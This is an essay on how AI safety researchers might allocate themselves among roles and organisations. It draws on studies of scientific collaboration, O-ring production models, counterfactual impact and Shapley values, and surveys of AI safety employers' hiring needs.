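Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent life scientists in the United States who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003 while still active in research. They followed 5,267 pairs of a star and a coauthor on a medical school faculty, and compared the bereaved coauthors with similar scientists whose star collaborators had lived. The bereaved coauthors' publication output, weighted toward highly cited journals, fell by 5 to 8% on average and never recovered. The drop became statistically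 significant only three or four years after the death, and its persistence suggests that grief was not the main cause.

Coauthors at the same institution as the star lost no more than those elsewhere, but coauthors whose topics were closest to the star's, measured by shared keywords, lost 12.2%. The loss was larger when the star's work was highly cited, but not when the star was especially well funded. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas rather than a patron, though they could not rule out some kinds of patronage, such as influence over journal editors.

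These losses are much smaller than the O-ring model would suggest. In that model, replacing a partner of quality 0.9 with one of 0.5 cuts a team's output by 44%. A loss of 5 to 8% looks more like researchers' separate outputs adding together, with a modest bonus for having a strong collaborator. But the average star had 47 coauthors, so the losses add up, very roughly, to the yearly output of two to four coauthors. The study covers faculty who mostly had their own projects and collaborators, so it is weak evidence about teams whose members all work on one product.

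Waldinger (2009), in *Peer Effects in Science*, used the Nazi dismissal of academics to test whether local colleagues make scientists more productive. In 1933 the government began to dismiss Jewish and "politically unreliable" academics. Within two years 13.6% of the physicists, 13.1% of the chemists and 18.3% of the mathematicians at German universities had lost their posts, including Albert Einstein and John von Neumann. Some departments lost many people and others none. Waldinger tracked every scientist in the three subjects at all 33 universities from 1925 to 1938, and found no evidence that those who stayed in the worst-hit departments became less productive than those in untouched ones. The result was the same when he counted only colleagues with the same specialism, such as theoretical physics. The published version (2011) reports that even very high-quality scientists did not affect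 the productivity of their local peers.

In the 2009 draft, however, losing a coauthor of average quality cut a scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. This happened only if the two had written something together in the previous four years. The abstract of the published version leaves these figures out, so they deserve less confidence than the finding about departments, but they agree with the American evidence that collaborators matter more than nearby colleagues.

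Students are an exception. An earlier abstract of the same research, also called *Peer Effects in Science*, reports that the quality of local faculty was very important for doctoral students, who did not yet have a professional network outside their university. Newcomers to AI safety therefore have more reason than established researchers to work near strong people.

Neither setting is much like AI safety. Waldinger argues that German science of the period resembled today's in its refereed journals and conferences, but those physicists did not need an employer's permission to study their subject. Some safety research requires access to a company's unreleased models and a great deal of computing power, and that is a good reason to join a lab regardless of how good the colleagues are.

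Evidence also suggests that strong people can do good by moving somewhere new. Moser, Voena and Waldinger's *German Jewish Emigrés and U.S. Invention* compares patenting in the research fields of chemists who fled to the United States with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields, mainly because the émigrés attracted new researchers rather than making existing ones more productive. But stars can also keep people out. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* finds that after a star dies, collaborators publish less and outsiders publish more, which suggests that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a field's living leaders. A safety agenda backed by several famous people might discourage rival approaches in the same way.

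### Which safety work multiplies

These studies measured other fields, so we have to judge how AI safety work combines from the way people organise it. Some of it is close to additive. Ten researchers who each pursue their own idea produce ten separate chances of a useful result, and one person's failure doesn't damage another's work. The total may even depend mostly on the best of the ten. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* presents a model of economic development in which inputs to production complement one another, so a problem at any point in the chain can reduce output substantially. Consumers in the model readily substitute one final good for another, so national income depends disproportionately on the most productive sectors. Independent research projects are like the final goods, so the priority is to get the best people working on promising ideas, in whatever teams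 suit them.

A safety evaluation in which a team tests a model for dangerous abilities before its release is closer to the O-ring model. Team members have to decide which abilities would be dangerous, write tasks that reveal them, get the model to perform at its best, keep the software running, interpret the results and persuade a decision-maker to act on them. If the testers fail to draw out what the model can do, the evaluation won't measure its real abilities, however careful the work at the other stages.

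Kremer's advice to put the strongest people on the last stages does not carry over easily to AI safety, because it depends on people noticing mistakes as they happen. A badly run test can make a dangerous model look safe, and the next person may not notice the error. Safety teams therefore need strong people at the early stages too.

Independent checks are more like the second pilot, because only one of the teams looking for a flaw has to find it. If an outside team has a 90% chance of finding the flaw, adding it to a weak internal team with a 50% chance raises the overall chance to 95%. Adding it to a strong internal team with a 90% chance raises the overall chance to only 99%. So, unlike an operations lead, a good outside tester helps most where the existing staff are weakest.

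The parts of a policy brief multiply each other's value. A brief needs a correct account of the technology, a proposal that lawyers can turn into law, and a reader with some power over the decision, and it is worth little if any one is missing. The values of briefs on different subjects mostly add up. Within one subject, returns diminish, and 80,000 Hours thinks a community gets a large part of the value of expertise from the first couple of people in each major area, who can advise everyone else.

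### When AI does some of the tasks

Researchers now hand parts of this work to AI systems, and economists have begun to adapt the O-ring model to such cases. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) assume that a worker divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others, which Gans and Goldfarb call the "focus" mechanism. Suppose someone with 60 hours does three tasks, and the quality of each is the hours spent on it divided by 40. At 20 hours each, every task has a quality of 0.5 and output is 0.125. If a machine does one task at the same quality of 0.5, the worker can spend 30 hours on each of the other two, and output rises to 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.28. Automating one task therefore changes the return to automating others, and the tasks that remain with people can become more valuable.

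Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, argue that AI can overturn comparative advantage. In their model, a person has to check AI's output, but if AI does several consecutive steps, the person checks only the last. Suppose that each check takes 20 minutes and that AI repeats the work until it passes. Cleaning a set of test results takes a person 15 minutes. AI gets it right 95% of the time, so giving AI only that step would take about 21 minutes of checking, and a person should do it instead. AI also drafts the report on the results, and gets that right 90% of the time. If a person does the cleaning and AI the drafting, the job takes 15 + 22 = 37 minutes. If AI does both steps before anyone checks, the job takes about 23 minutes, so AI should do the cleaning too, even though a person is the better choice for that step alone.

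Demirer and colleagues also studied how people use AI now by combining data on occupations and business processes with records of AI use from Anthropic's Economic Index. Steps done by AI came in consecutive runs far more often than expected by chance, and AI was more likely to do a given step when it also did the neighbouring ones. They relied on a language model to order the tasks in each occupation, but they found the same pattern in business processes that practitioners had documented.

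The saving depends on the final check catching mistakes made earlier in the chain. It is reasonable to expect this when a sales report looks wrong, but much less so when a safety test wrongly finds nothing. A team that uses AI for long stretches of an evaluation therefore has good reason to give the checking to one of its best people. Who stays on the team may also depend on more than ability at a task. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025) models a project that succeeds only if every task does, with workers who may slack, and finds that the firm's best plan never replaces the middle worker with AI.

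### A few laboratories or many organisations

The O-ring model favours grouping strong people in the same teams over placing one in each of many weak teams, but it does not imply that the strongest people should all join the same few laboratories. Kremer allows firms to copy the production process as many times as they like, so ten strong teams at ten organisations satisfy the model as well as ten strong teams at one.

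Clustering wins in the first example partly because the two teams' outputs are added together. The value of safety work at different organisations may combine in other ways. The table below uses the same four people, of quality 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, and still multiplies qualities within each team.

| How the two teams' results combine | Clustered (0.81 and 0.25) | Mixed (0.45 and 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
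| Results add | **1.06** | 0.90 |
| One success is enough | **0.86** | 0.70 |
| Every team must succeed | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Only the weaker team's result counts | 0.25 | **0.45** |

The case for putting the strongest researchers together is best when one success is enough, as when the goal is a technique that everyone can use once somebody has found it, such as a reliable way to detect deception in AI systems. If several companies are each building a system that could cause a catastrophe, every safety team must succeed, and clustering has no advantage, because the product of four numbers is the same however they are grouped. With Kremer and Maskin's formula, where the lead counts for more, it is better to spread the strongest researchers across teams. Clustered teams would both succeed with a probability of 0.729 × 0.125 = 0.09, and mixed teams with strong leads with a probability of 0.405²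 = 0.16. In information security, the weakest team's result may be the only one that matters, since a thief who wants a powerful model can choose the company with the worst defences.

So the same person might do best to join a strong team if they are looking for new safety techniques, but to lead a team at a less careful company if they are applying known ones. Leading a team there works only if the company will act on what its safety staff tell it.

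The evidence on scientists also suggests that spreading strong people across organizations does less harm than it first appears. If established researchers gain from collaborators on the same topic and little from people who work nearby, one who moves to a nonprofit can keep much of the benefit by continuing to write papers with former colleagues. Confidentiality may prevent this when either party works at an AI company or in a sensitive part of government.

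A government official who explains AI to ministers can do useful work without technical colleagues, and the first such person in a department may be very valuable. But a government unit that tests models needs people who can do every stage of the work, so one brilliant evaluator with weak colleagues will achieve little. Such a unit should hire several strong people at about the same time.

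## How to count your impact when other people respond

Ana, Ben and Cho do best with Ana in policy, but only if Ben then takes the research job. If he doesn't, the job stays empty and the group has given up research worth 10 for policy work worth 9. Anyone who takes a role for the sake of a wider group is relying on a guess about what other people will do next, so they need a way to include those reactions when they estimate their own impact.

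### The job, the replacement and the replacement's next job

Suppose Amy is offered a job in which her work would be worth 10 units. If she turned it down, there is a 90% chance that the employer would hire Bob, whose work there would be worth 8. On average, the employer would get 7.2 units without her, so she adds 2.8, not the 10 that the simplest estimate would give. Economists and charity evaluators use the term "counterfactual impact" for this difference between what happens with someone and what would have happened without them. Many people who know the idea stop the calculation here.

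In *Doing good together*, 80,000 Hours adds a third term. If Amy takes the job, Bob goes and does something else, and if the two of them want the same things, his next-best work is probably valuable in her eyes too. This is the freed-up value of her choice. Suppose that Bob would do work worth 6 at another AI safety organisation. Amy frees him only if he would otherwise have held the job, so she adds 90% of 6, which is 5.4, and her impact rises to 8.2. As a formula:

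impact = V − p × R + p × F

V is what you would produce in the job, p is the probability that a replacement would take it if you didn't, R is what the replacement would produce there, and F is what they would produce elsewhere because you took it. (80,000 Hours' version is simpler because it assumes Bob would do the job as well as Amy.) The last two terms combine into p × (R − F), so the deduction depends on how much less the replacement would produce elsewhere. If Bob would do equally good work somewhere else, Amy can count the full 10.

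If Amy has a second offer, worth 5 units, from an organisation that can't find anyone else, her best choice depends on Bob.

| What Bob does if Amy takes the first job | Amy's impact in the first job | Her better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work worth 6 | 10 − 7.2 + 5.4 = 8.2 | First job |
| Safety work worth 3 | 10 − 7.2 + 2.7 = 5.5 | First job, narrowly |
| Leaves the field | 10 − 7.2 + 0 = 2.8 | Second job |

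The fact that Bob would do the first job anyway is a poor reason for Amy to refuse it if he would go on to other good work once she took it. It is a much better reason if he would leave AI safety for advertising. The same applies if Bob would stay in the field but cares about different things, because his next job may then be worth little by Amy's standards.

Bob's next job may have had another candidate. Suppose he is worth 7 at the second organisation and displaces Ed, who would have been worth 6 there. If Ed then fills a post worth 5 that would otherwise have stayed empty, the three produce 10 + 7 + 5 = 22, compared with 8 + 6 = 14 without Amy, so her impact is 8. If there is no third post and Ed leaves the field, the total is 17 and her impact is 3. The formula still works if F is the net gain from Bob's move, which is 6 in the first case and 1 in the second.

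So one more good candidate adds roughly a job's worth of work in a field with empty posts, but only a small improvement in quality in a field where candidates outnumber posts. For the second kind of field, *Replaceability concerns and possible responses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises people to apply to effective altruism organisations that suit them, but also to apply for useful jobs elsewhere, where they are less likely to displace someone just as good.

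### How replaceability was oversold

80,000 Hours did not always include the third term, and its early advice did some damage. One of its first ideas was the replaceability argument. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the job if you had not. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations seems to save 100 lives, but someone else would probably have performed many of those operations if the surgeon had not entered the profession.

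In 2015 Todd withdrew much of this in 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. He still thought the argument was sound, but it shows only that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller, and half of a large impact is still large. He gave three reasons why the reduction might be modest. The employer might fail to hire anyone else at the same salary (low p), the top candidate might be much better than the runner-up (low R), and the runner-up would be free to work somewhere else (high F).

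Todd apologised because he feared that the simple version had put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself. 80,000 Hours reports that it had already put off several candidates for a research job, who worried about being replaceable and didn't join. The charity hired Rob Wiblin, who was probably better than any of them, but he had been running the Centre for Effective Altruism. A colleague moved half of his time there to cover the gap, which took him away from the Global Priorities Project, and that project then had to search for a new director. If one of the candidates who dropped out had taken the job, both organisations would have avoided a disruptive change of leadership. The candidates had compared themselves with the person who would be hired instead, but overlooked the effect of that person leaving their current job.

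Todd also objected to people using replaceability to excuse harmful work, such as taking a damaging job in finance because the firm would otherwise find somebody else. Here too, replaceability may reduce the harm a person adds without eliminating it, since the firm may not find anybody else. And most moral theories that look beyond consequences forbid harming a person even if someone else is about to do it, so they forbid shooting a hitman's target before the hitman does.

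### How sure Ana needs to be of Ben

Ana's choice between research and policy depends on two guesses about Ben. Suppose that Cho stays in operations, producing 4, and that q is the probability that Ben fills the research post if Ana goes into policy. If he doesn't, the post stays empty and he leaves the field. With Ana in policy, she produces 9, Cho produces 4, and Ben produces 8 with probability q, so the group produces 13 + 8q on average.

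If Ana takes the research job, the group gets 10 from her and 4 from Cho. The total is 14 if Ben then leaves the field and 17 if he moves to policy, where he adds 3. Policy is therefore Ana's better choice when q is above 1/8 in the first case and above 1/2 in the second. If it is uncertain what Ben would do, the threshold lies between 1/8 and 1/2 and rises with the chance that he would take the policy job.

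| Chance that Ben goes into policy if Ana takes research | Group's average total with Ana in research | Ana should choose policy if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14 | 12.5% |
| 50% | 15.5 | 31% |
| 100% | 17 | 50% |

The threshold in the first row is low because Ana gives up only 1 unit of her own output by going into policy, and the group gains a chance of Ben's 8. If Ben would leave the field without the research post, Ana drives him out by taking it. The more willing he is to do other work in the field, the less the group loses when she takes the post, and the surer she should be that he would fill it before she leaves it to him.

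Cho may respond too. If Ana goes into policy and nobody takes the research job, Cho could move from operations to research, where she would produce 5 instead of 4. The group's average would then be 14 + 7q, which is above 14 for any q above zero and above 17 for any q above 3/7, or about 43%. Having a second person who is willing to move makes Ana's bet safer, even though Cho is the weakest researcher of the three.

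A delay in filling the job has much the same effect as uncertainty about whether Ben will take it. If he is certain to take the job, but the employer needs six months of a two-year period to find and hire him, he does the work for only three quarters of the time. Over those two years the group does as well as it would on average with a q of 0.75. That is 19 units, which is less than the 21 in the ideal plan but still more than 17.

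### What makes people responsive

Responsiveness is how much other people change their choices in reaction to yours. Single-player reasoning assumes they don't change them at all, which is sometimes right. For example, 80,000 Hours describes donors who give to a cause because of an emotional connection. They will give the same amount whatever you do, so you can work out which good projects they will miss and fund the best of those. At the other extreme, everybody in a community would swap into any job the community considers good enough to fill. Most groups are somewhere between the two.

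If other people won't change roles in response to your choice, the role you would have in the best coordinated plan may not be the one where you add the most. In the example of Carlie and Dave, with one opening in each role, the best plan is for Carlie to do outreach, where she produces 7, and Dave to do research, where he produces 1. But suppose, as 80,000 Hours does in its article on comparative advantage, that Dave will do outreach whatever happens. Carlie would then add nothing by going into outreach too, so she should do research, where she adds 2 and brings the pair's total to 6.

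This conclusion assumes that Dave keeps the outreach post. If the employer would rather have Carlie, she produces 7 there and Dave produces nothing, which is still better than 6. An employer who picks the stronger candidate can therefore recover some of the output lost when Dave won't move. If Dave does keep the post unless he chooses to move, Carlie has to judge how likely he is to move. The pair produce 8 if he moves, but only the 4 he makes in outreach if he stays. Aiming for outreach is worth it only if he is more likely than not to move.

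80,000 Hours says a community's responsiveness depends on three things. The first is how well information spreads about which work is needed, whether by word of mouth, surveys or employers' hiring decisions. The second is whether people act on that information, since someone who cares mostly about enjoying their job won't move because a stranger has filled a gap. The third is how far people agree about what is best. If Amy and Bob disagree, he is less likely to want the job when she turns it down, which lowers p and makes her harder to replace. But if he would have taken it and goes elsewhere because of her, she values his work there less, which lowers F and reduces her impact.

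80,000 Hours thinks the effective altruism community is at least somewhat responsive, because word eventually gets out about which roles are hard to fill and at least some people are willing to fill them. This is an impression, and nobody seems to have published the most direct evidence, which would be figures on what the runners-up for AI safety jobs did next. An applicant can get a little of this evidence by asking the hiring manager what the other candidates would do if they didn't get the job. The manager may be guessing, but will usually guess better than the applicant.

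### The portfolio approach, step by step

In the portfolio approach described by 80,000 Hours, people first list the opportunities that are good enough for the community to take, meaning those above the "community bar". They then work out how the community's members would ideally divide themselves among these opportunities. Finally, each person asks what they can do over the next few years to move the community towards that division. Someone using single-player reasoning instead starts by predicting what everyone else will do and then picks the best remaining option, so they can't discover that two people should swap roles.

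Suppose someone is choosing between earning to give as a software engineer and taking an operations job at a nonprofit. They are a good engineer and would be average at operations, so on personal fit alone they should choose engineering. But another member of the community is choosing between the same operations job and a career in finance, where they could donate even more than the engineer. The engineer should take the operations job so that the other person is free to go into finance. If the other person hates finance and would refuse to go, there is no reason to swap, so the engineer should first check what the other person would actually do.

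The approach also changes which skills are worth learning. Someone acting alone has reason to stay flexible so they can move to whatever others neglect. If everyone does this, the community ends up with many generalists and too few specialists in fields such as epidemiology. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Greg Lewis, a doctor who decided to work on biological risks partly because few others in the community had medical training. Someone with the same background who considered only which problem was most pressing might have retrained in machine learning.

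Trying an uncertain path is also worth more in a group. Suppose a researcher could spend a year on a neglected approach to AI safety, with a 5% chance of finding that it is better than the usual ones by 3 units per person per year. If only the researcher switched, the attempt would be worth 0.15 units a year on average. If 40 colleagues switched as well, it would be worth 41 times as much, or about 6. 80,000 Hours suggests, as a very rough rule, that 5 to 30% of a community's resources should go into gaining information, by research or by testing new approaches. But if colleagues would ignore the result, the attempt is worth only 0.15, so a community that doesn't respond to new results should explore less.

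Diminishing returns are another reason to spread out. Even if everyone in the community agreed on which problem mattered most, 80,000 Hours would put only about 40% of the community's people there. It would put roughly 23% in the next one or two problems, 12% in research on priorities, 15% across neglected areas that might become important, and 10% in areas with a high chance of visible success. It warns that any of these figures could easily be off by 10 percentage points or more. The figures are for whole causes, such as AI or global poverty, not for dividing people within AI safety. Someone choosing between research agendas should still ask which of the worthwhile ones has too few people, which may not be the one they rank first.

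### Coordinating without a group mind

The portfolio approach asks people to view their community more like a single entity that maximises its impact. The philosopher Hilary Greaves argues in her talk *Doing good together: Collectivism vs. coordination* that this doesn't have to mean the community makes the decision instead of the person. She separates two ideas that people often confuse. She rejects collectivism, the claim that on some large problems no individual makes any difference, so we have to ask what the group should do, but she accepts coordination, the claim that some of the best things an individual can do involve talking to other people and making plans with them.

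Greaves is arguing against a criticism that the philosopher Amia Srinivasan made in a review of a book on effective altruism. Srinivasan called the movement "profoundly individualistic", and Greaves reads her as saying that this was why it favoured malaria nets over political change. Jeff McMahan replied that he is neither a community nor a state, and can decide only what he himself will do. Greaves has some sympathy with that reply but thinks it concedes too much, because it doesn't challenge the claim that people who reason as individuals will see no point in collective action.

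To test that claim, she imagines a supermarket that orders 25 more chickens from the slaughterhouse each time it sells the 25th. Most customers cause no extra deaths, but none of them knows where they fall in the sequence. Each has a 24 in 25 chance of causing no deaths and a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25, an average of one death, the same as if they had asked a farmer to kill a chicken for them. Similarly, none of the quarter of a million people at the 1963 march on Washington knew what size of crowd would sway the government or how many others would come, so each of them added something on average.

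Greaves allows one exception. If a customer knew where the thresholds were, and that 578 other people would buy chickens that day, they could be sure their own purchase changed nothing. All 579 customers could know this at once, and together they would still cause the deaths. She finds such certainty implausible for climate change or political reform. It is easier to imagine in AI safety, where a job may have only a few candidates who know one another well.

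Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, relays an example of how two well-informed people can get stuck with a worse outcome. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. One large project needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, and two smaller projects need $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If both give to the large project, neither can do better by switching alone, because the large project would fail and the total would drop from 15 to 10. If both switched, the total would be 20, so each can correctly work out the effect of their own donation and they can still end up 5 units short.

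Greaves would answer that the list of actions is incomplete, because Alice can also telephone Bob. The call is an individual action with an ordinary expected value. Ana can value a call to Ben in the same way, without a theory of group agency. Suppose she puts q at 40% and is sure that he would take the policy job if she took research. If she has to decide without asking him, she should take research, which gives 17, because policy gives 13 + 3.2 = 16.2. If she asks first, there is a 40% chance that he says yes to research and the group gets 21, and a 60% chance that he says no and it gets 17. The average is 18.6, so the conversation is worth 1.6 units if Ben answers honestly.

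### Credit that adds up to more than the whole

If Alice and Bob both give to the large project, each can truthfully say that 15 units of good would not have happened without them. Their claims add up to 30, twice what the project achieved. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* describes the same effect with four organisations, each of them necessary for a benefit of x. Each one's counterfactual impact is x, but the impact of all four together is also x, not 4x. In an example from 80,000 Hours, Amy performs CPR on a drowning man while Bob calls an ambulance. The man would have died if either had not helped, so each of them saved his life. The mismatch is harmless because what would have happened without Amy and what would have happened without Bob are separate questions, and their answers need not add up to one life.

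When two groups are both necessary for a result, each can claim all of it as its impact, and donors who fund both on that basis can overpay. In 80,000 Hours' example, GiveWell, a charity evaluator, does some research, and The Life You Can Save, which encourages people to donate, publicises it. Together they raise $10 that neither could have raised alone. Each asks its own donors for $6 and cites the full $10 as its impact. Both look like good value, but the donors have spent $12 to raise $10. Donors can avoid this by evaluating the two organisations as one whenever there is a risk of paying twice. The same problem arises in a safety team that would fail without either its research lead or its head of operations. Each can claim the team's whole output, and a funder who set both salaries on that basis would overpay.

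Sometimes a donor should count the full amount twice. If GiveWell has already paid for the research, and would have done so regardless, the donor only has to consider what the publicity adds, and it is worth paying up to $10 for that.

Counterfactual credit can also add up to less than the total impact. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at roughly the same time, so calculus would still have existed if either one had not invented it, and each has a counterfactual impact of zero. Sempere applies this to AI with a case where ten people each release a copy of a dangerous model, and the first release does all the damage. Each of the ten can say that the other nine would have done it anyway. Todd objected to this excuse when people used it to justify taking harmful jobs.

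Sempere's solution is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. To calculate it, you list every order in which the participants could arrive and note how much the total rises when each one does. Each person's share is their average over all the orders. In the large project, whoever arrives first adds nothing and whoever arrives second adds 15, so Alice and Bob get 7.5 each. Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for calculus, and each of the ten people gets a tenth of the damage. The shares always add up to the total.

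Sempere also applies the method to hiring. An organisation has a post worth 100 units and seven equally good applicants, all of whom would otherwise be idle. Any one applicant's counterfactual impact is zero, and the organisation's is 100. Sempere gives the Shapley values as about 86 for the organisation and 2.4 for each applicant, but those are the figures for six applicants. With seven, the organisation gets 87.5, because it adds 100 unless it arrives first, which happens in one in eight orderings. Each applicant gets about 1.8. Most of the credit therefore goes to whoever created the post, as in the earlier example of Dee, who was waiting for a role.

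The Shapley value is less reliable as a guide to choosing. Sempere argues that if everyone maximised their own Shapley value, the total would be as high as possible. For Alice and Bob, this works if both are still deciding, because each prefers a share of 10 to one of 7.5. But suppose Bob has already given his $1,000 to the large project and can't get it back. If Alice still compares 7.5 with 10, she funds a small project, and the world gets 10 units instead of 15. She should treat Bob's gift as fixed and count the full 15 units from finishing the large project. The method gives the right answer only if she first judges which other people might still change their minds, so she still has to consider how responsive they are.

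An applicant can make the same mistake. Suppose one of the seven could instead do a project worth 1 unit that nobody else would do. The project looks worse than their 1.8-unit share of the job. But the world gets 101 units if they do the project and leave the job to one of the other six, and only 100 if they take the job.

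## What AI safety employers say they lack

Someone who passes up a job so that another candidate can take it assumes that one exists. Shadow prices would show which jobs lack candidates, but nobody publishes them, so career advisers ask employers which kinds of worker they want and can't find, and call these talent gaps. Since 2017, several organisations have surveyed people who lead or hire for AI safety and effective altruism groups. No survey had more than 38 respondents, and the organisations mostly asked people they already knew, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single ranking.

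### The early surveys

80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports a survey of 38 people from 17 organisations, most of whom answered at a leaders' forum in Oakland, California. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reports a second survey, answered by 37 people, about two thirds of those contacted. In both years, respondents chose the skills their own organisation needed more of and, separately, those the whole effective altruism community did. In 2018 they could pick up to six of 23 skills for each question, looking five years ahead. The table shows how many people chose each skill.

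| Skill | 2017, own organisation | 2017, whole community | 2018, own organisation | 2018, whole community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10 | 13 | 20 | 21 |
| Management | 15 | 18 | 20 | 17 |
| Generalist researchers | 20 | 13 | 19 | 14 |
| Government and policy | 6 | 23 | 7 | 23 |
| Machine learning and AI | 9 | 14 | 11 | 19 |
| Philosophy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

"Generalist researchers" here means people who study broad questions, such as which problems matter most. They are different from the generalists who run operations and programmes.

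Demand for operations staff roughly doubled in a year. Demand for a skill can also fall quickly. 80,000 Hours recalls significant demand for web developers in 2016, but in 2017 no respondent named web development as something the whole community needed. Policy experts ranked first among the community's needs in both years, though few leaders wanted them for their own organisations. 80,000 Hours couldn't tell whether respondents wanted these experts to work in government, join outside policy groups or found new ones.

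Leaders in both surveys also rated how far a lack of talent and a lack of funding held their organisations back, on a scale from 0 to 4. A lack of talent scored 2.5 in 2017 and 2.8 in 2018, and a lack of funding scored 1.2 and 1.5. For 2019, agent18's personal blog post *Is EA bottlenecked* gives ratings of 3 out of 5 for talent and 1 for funding.

Many readers took these scores to mean that the community needed more capable people of any kind. In April 2019 80,000 Hours added a warning to both reports that the phrase "talent gaps" had caused confusion, and that naming the particular skills a problem needs was much more useful. In terms of shadow prices, a shortage of managers does not raise the value of another philosopher. *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* adds that academia, policy and relevant companies could absorb far more people than effective altruism nonprofits could.

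These surveys are weak evidence about AI safety in particular. Only about five of the 37 respondents in the 2018 survey worked at AI companies or at groups devoted to AI risk, and many respondents answered hard questions in a hurry. In 2017, several gave the reciprocal of the number they meant.

Justen, Base and Li, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, surveyed AI safety experts in 2023. They wrote to 54 people at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and 19 replied. One question was which groups the field should try harder to reach, allowing for how difficult each group is to recruit. Respondents ranked information security experts first, academics in machine learning or computer science second, and promising doctoral students in machine learning third. Governance respondents put current policymakers second, while technical researchers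 ranked doctoral students level with security experts.

The question was about outreach, so the ranking shows where respondents thought more recruiting would help, which may differ from the jobs that are hardest to fill. Justen and colleagues also warn that the answers reflect the views of experts whom experienced staff at their organisation knew well.

### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

Employers of technical researchers gave a more detailed account in 2024, when yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS (yams is a username) interviewed 31 researchers, organisation leaders, funders and policy experts for between half an hour and two hours each. They sorted people who do or support research into three types:

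- Iterators run experiments quickly, learn from the results and choose the next experiment. They usually work on an agenda that someone else has set, though experienced ones develop good judgement about what to try.
- Connectors link theory with experiment and create new agendas. They take a long time to become useful, because they first have to absorb and argue over many ways of thinking about the problem.
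- Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators, where they make other researchers more productive.

Employers' preferences depended on the size and kind of organisation.

| Type of organisation | First priority | Second priority |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical groups with fewer than 10 full-time staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
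| Technical groups with 10 to 30 full-time staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Safety teams at large companies needed people to run a backlog of experiments. Most small groups had formed around one Connector's idea, so they wanted people to test that idea and had little use for a second Connector with a different one. They could also manage themselves, and few could afford a manager. As groups approached 20 staff, they began to need people to run projects and look after the researchers. In independent research, the preference for Iterators came from funders, who wanted more proposals on a few established directions and fewer speculative new agendas.

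A commenter on the report objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. An organisation has one founder and many employees, so its vacancies are weak evidence of whether the field needs more founders. yams and colleagues deliberately said little about founding new organisations. They found many inexperienced Connectors applying to training programmes and few employers who wanted them, which is good evidence about vacancies. But a Connector who founds a successful organisation creates jobs for Iterators and Amplifiers that interviews with existing employers can't measure.

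A member of Anthropic's interpretability team disputed the ranking for large companies. The team regarded managers as its most important hire and expected a lack of management capacity to limit its growth. It also wanted research engineers more than the report suggested. yams replied that one manager makes room for 5 to 10 more Iterators, and added that many interviewees had said they wanted something like 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors.

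The two views are compatible. An employer can have far more vacancies for Iterators and still gain more from hiring another manager, because it can't fill several of those vacancies without one. By yams's rough estimate, a manager is worth 2.5 to 5 employees to an organisation that couldn't otherwise have taken on the team.

The types also differ in how easily employers can find them outside AI safety. Other industries train many capable managers, and organisations often hired Amplifiers with little previous contact with the field. Even so, yams and colleagues saw too few Amplifiers arriving from other fields to meet demand. They thought it nearly impossible to hire a ready-made Connector from outside, and Iterators from outside could need six months or more of extra training.

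### Too few people to supervise the rest

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS conducted 23 more interviews, this time with hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, for-profit safety firms and government bodies. They mainly complained of a lack of senior researchers who could supervise others. Many talented junior people were entering the field, but each senior person could mentor only a few of them well, so even organisations with money couldn't take on many.

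If a senior researcher can spare 20 hours a week for supervision, five recruits who each need 4 hours will fill that time. A recruit who needs 10 hours uses half of it, while one who needs one hour uses very little. The employer may therefore choose the person who needs one hour over a more gifted one who needs ten, because the nine hours saved could go to supervising other recruits.

Employers can be short of staff and still turn away able applicants because they look for people who can set their own direction and contribute immediately, and those are mostly experienced researchers. A bad hire also wastes supervision that somebody else could have used. Employers therefore rely heavily on references from trusted colleagues who have worked with the candidate, which they find more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. An applicant without such a reference may be good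 enough for the job but unable to show it.

Fellowships help because employers can watch a person work for several months. Some interviewees thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research. Employers also wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow, because almost all ordinary academic references are positive.

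Hiring only people who need little supervision prolongs the shortage of mentors, because fewer juniors get the experience they need to become mentors themselves. Internal headcount limits also prevented teams at some larger organisations from hiring, even when they clearly had room for more people.

MATS distinguishes research jobs at the largest AI companies from the work of building safety measures into products. These measures have to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at following instructions or writing code. Companies usually fill the product safety jobs with their own engineers, who already know their systems. An engineer at such a company may therefore face far fewer rivals for product safety work than an equally skilled outsider would for a research job.

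Interviewees in 2025 still preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments. Demand for Amplifiers was also growing. The MATS interviewer, John Teichman, said they had not formally checked how well the 2024 findings had held up. His impression was that the three types were still useful, though employers increasingly wanted people who combined the skills of Iterators and Connectors.

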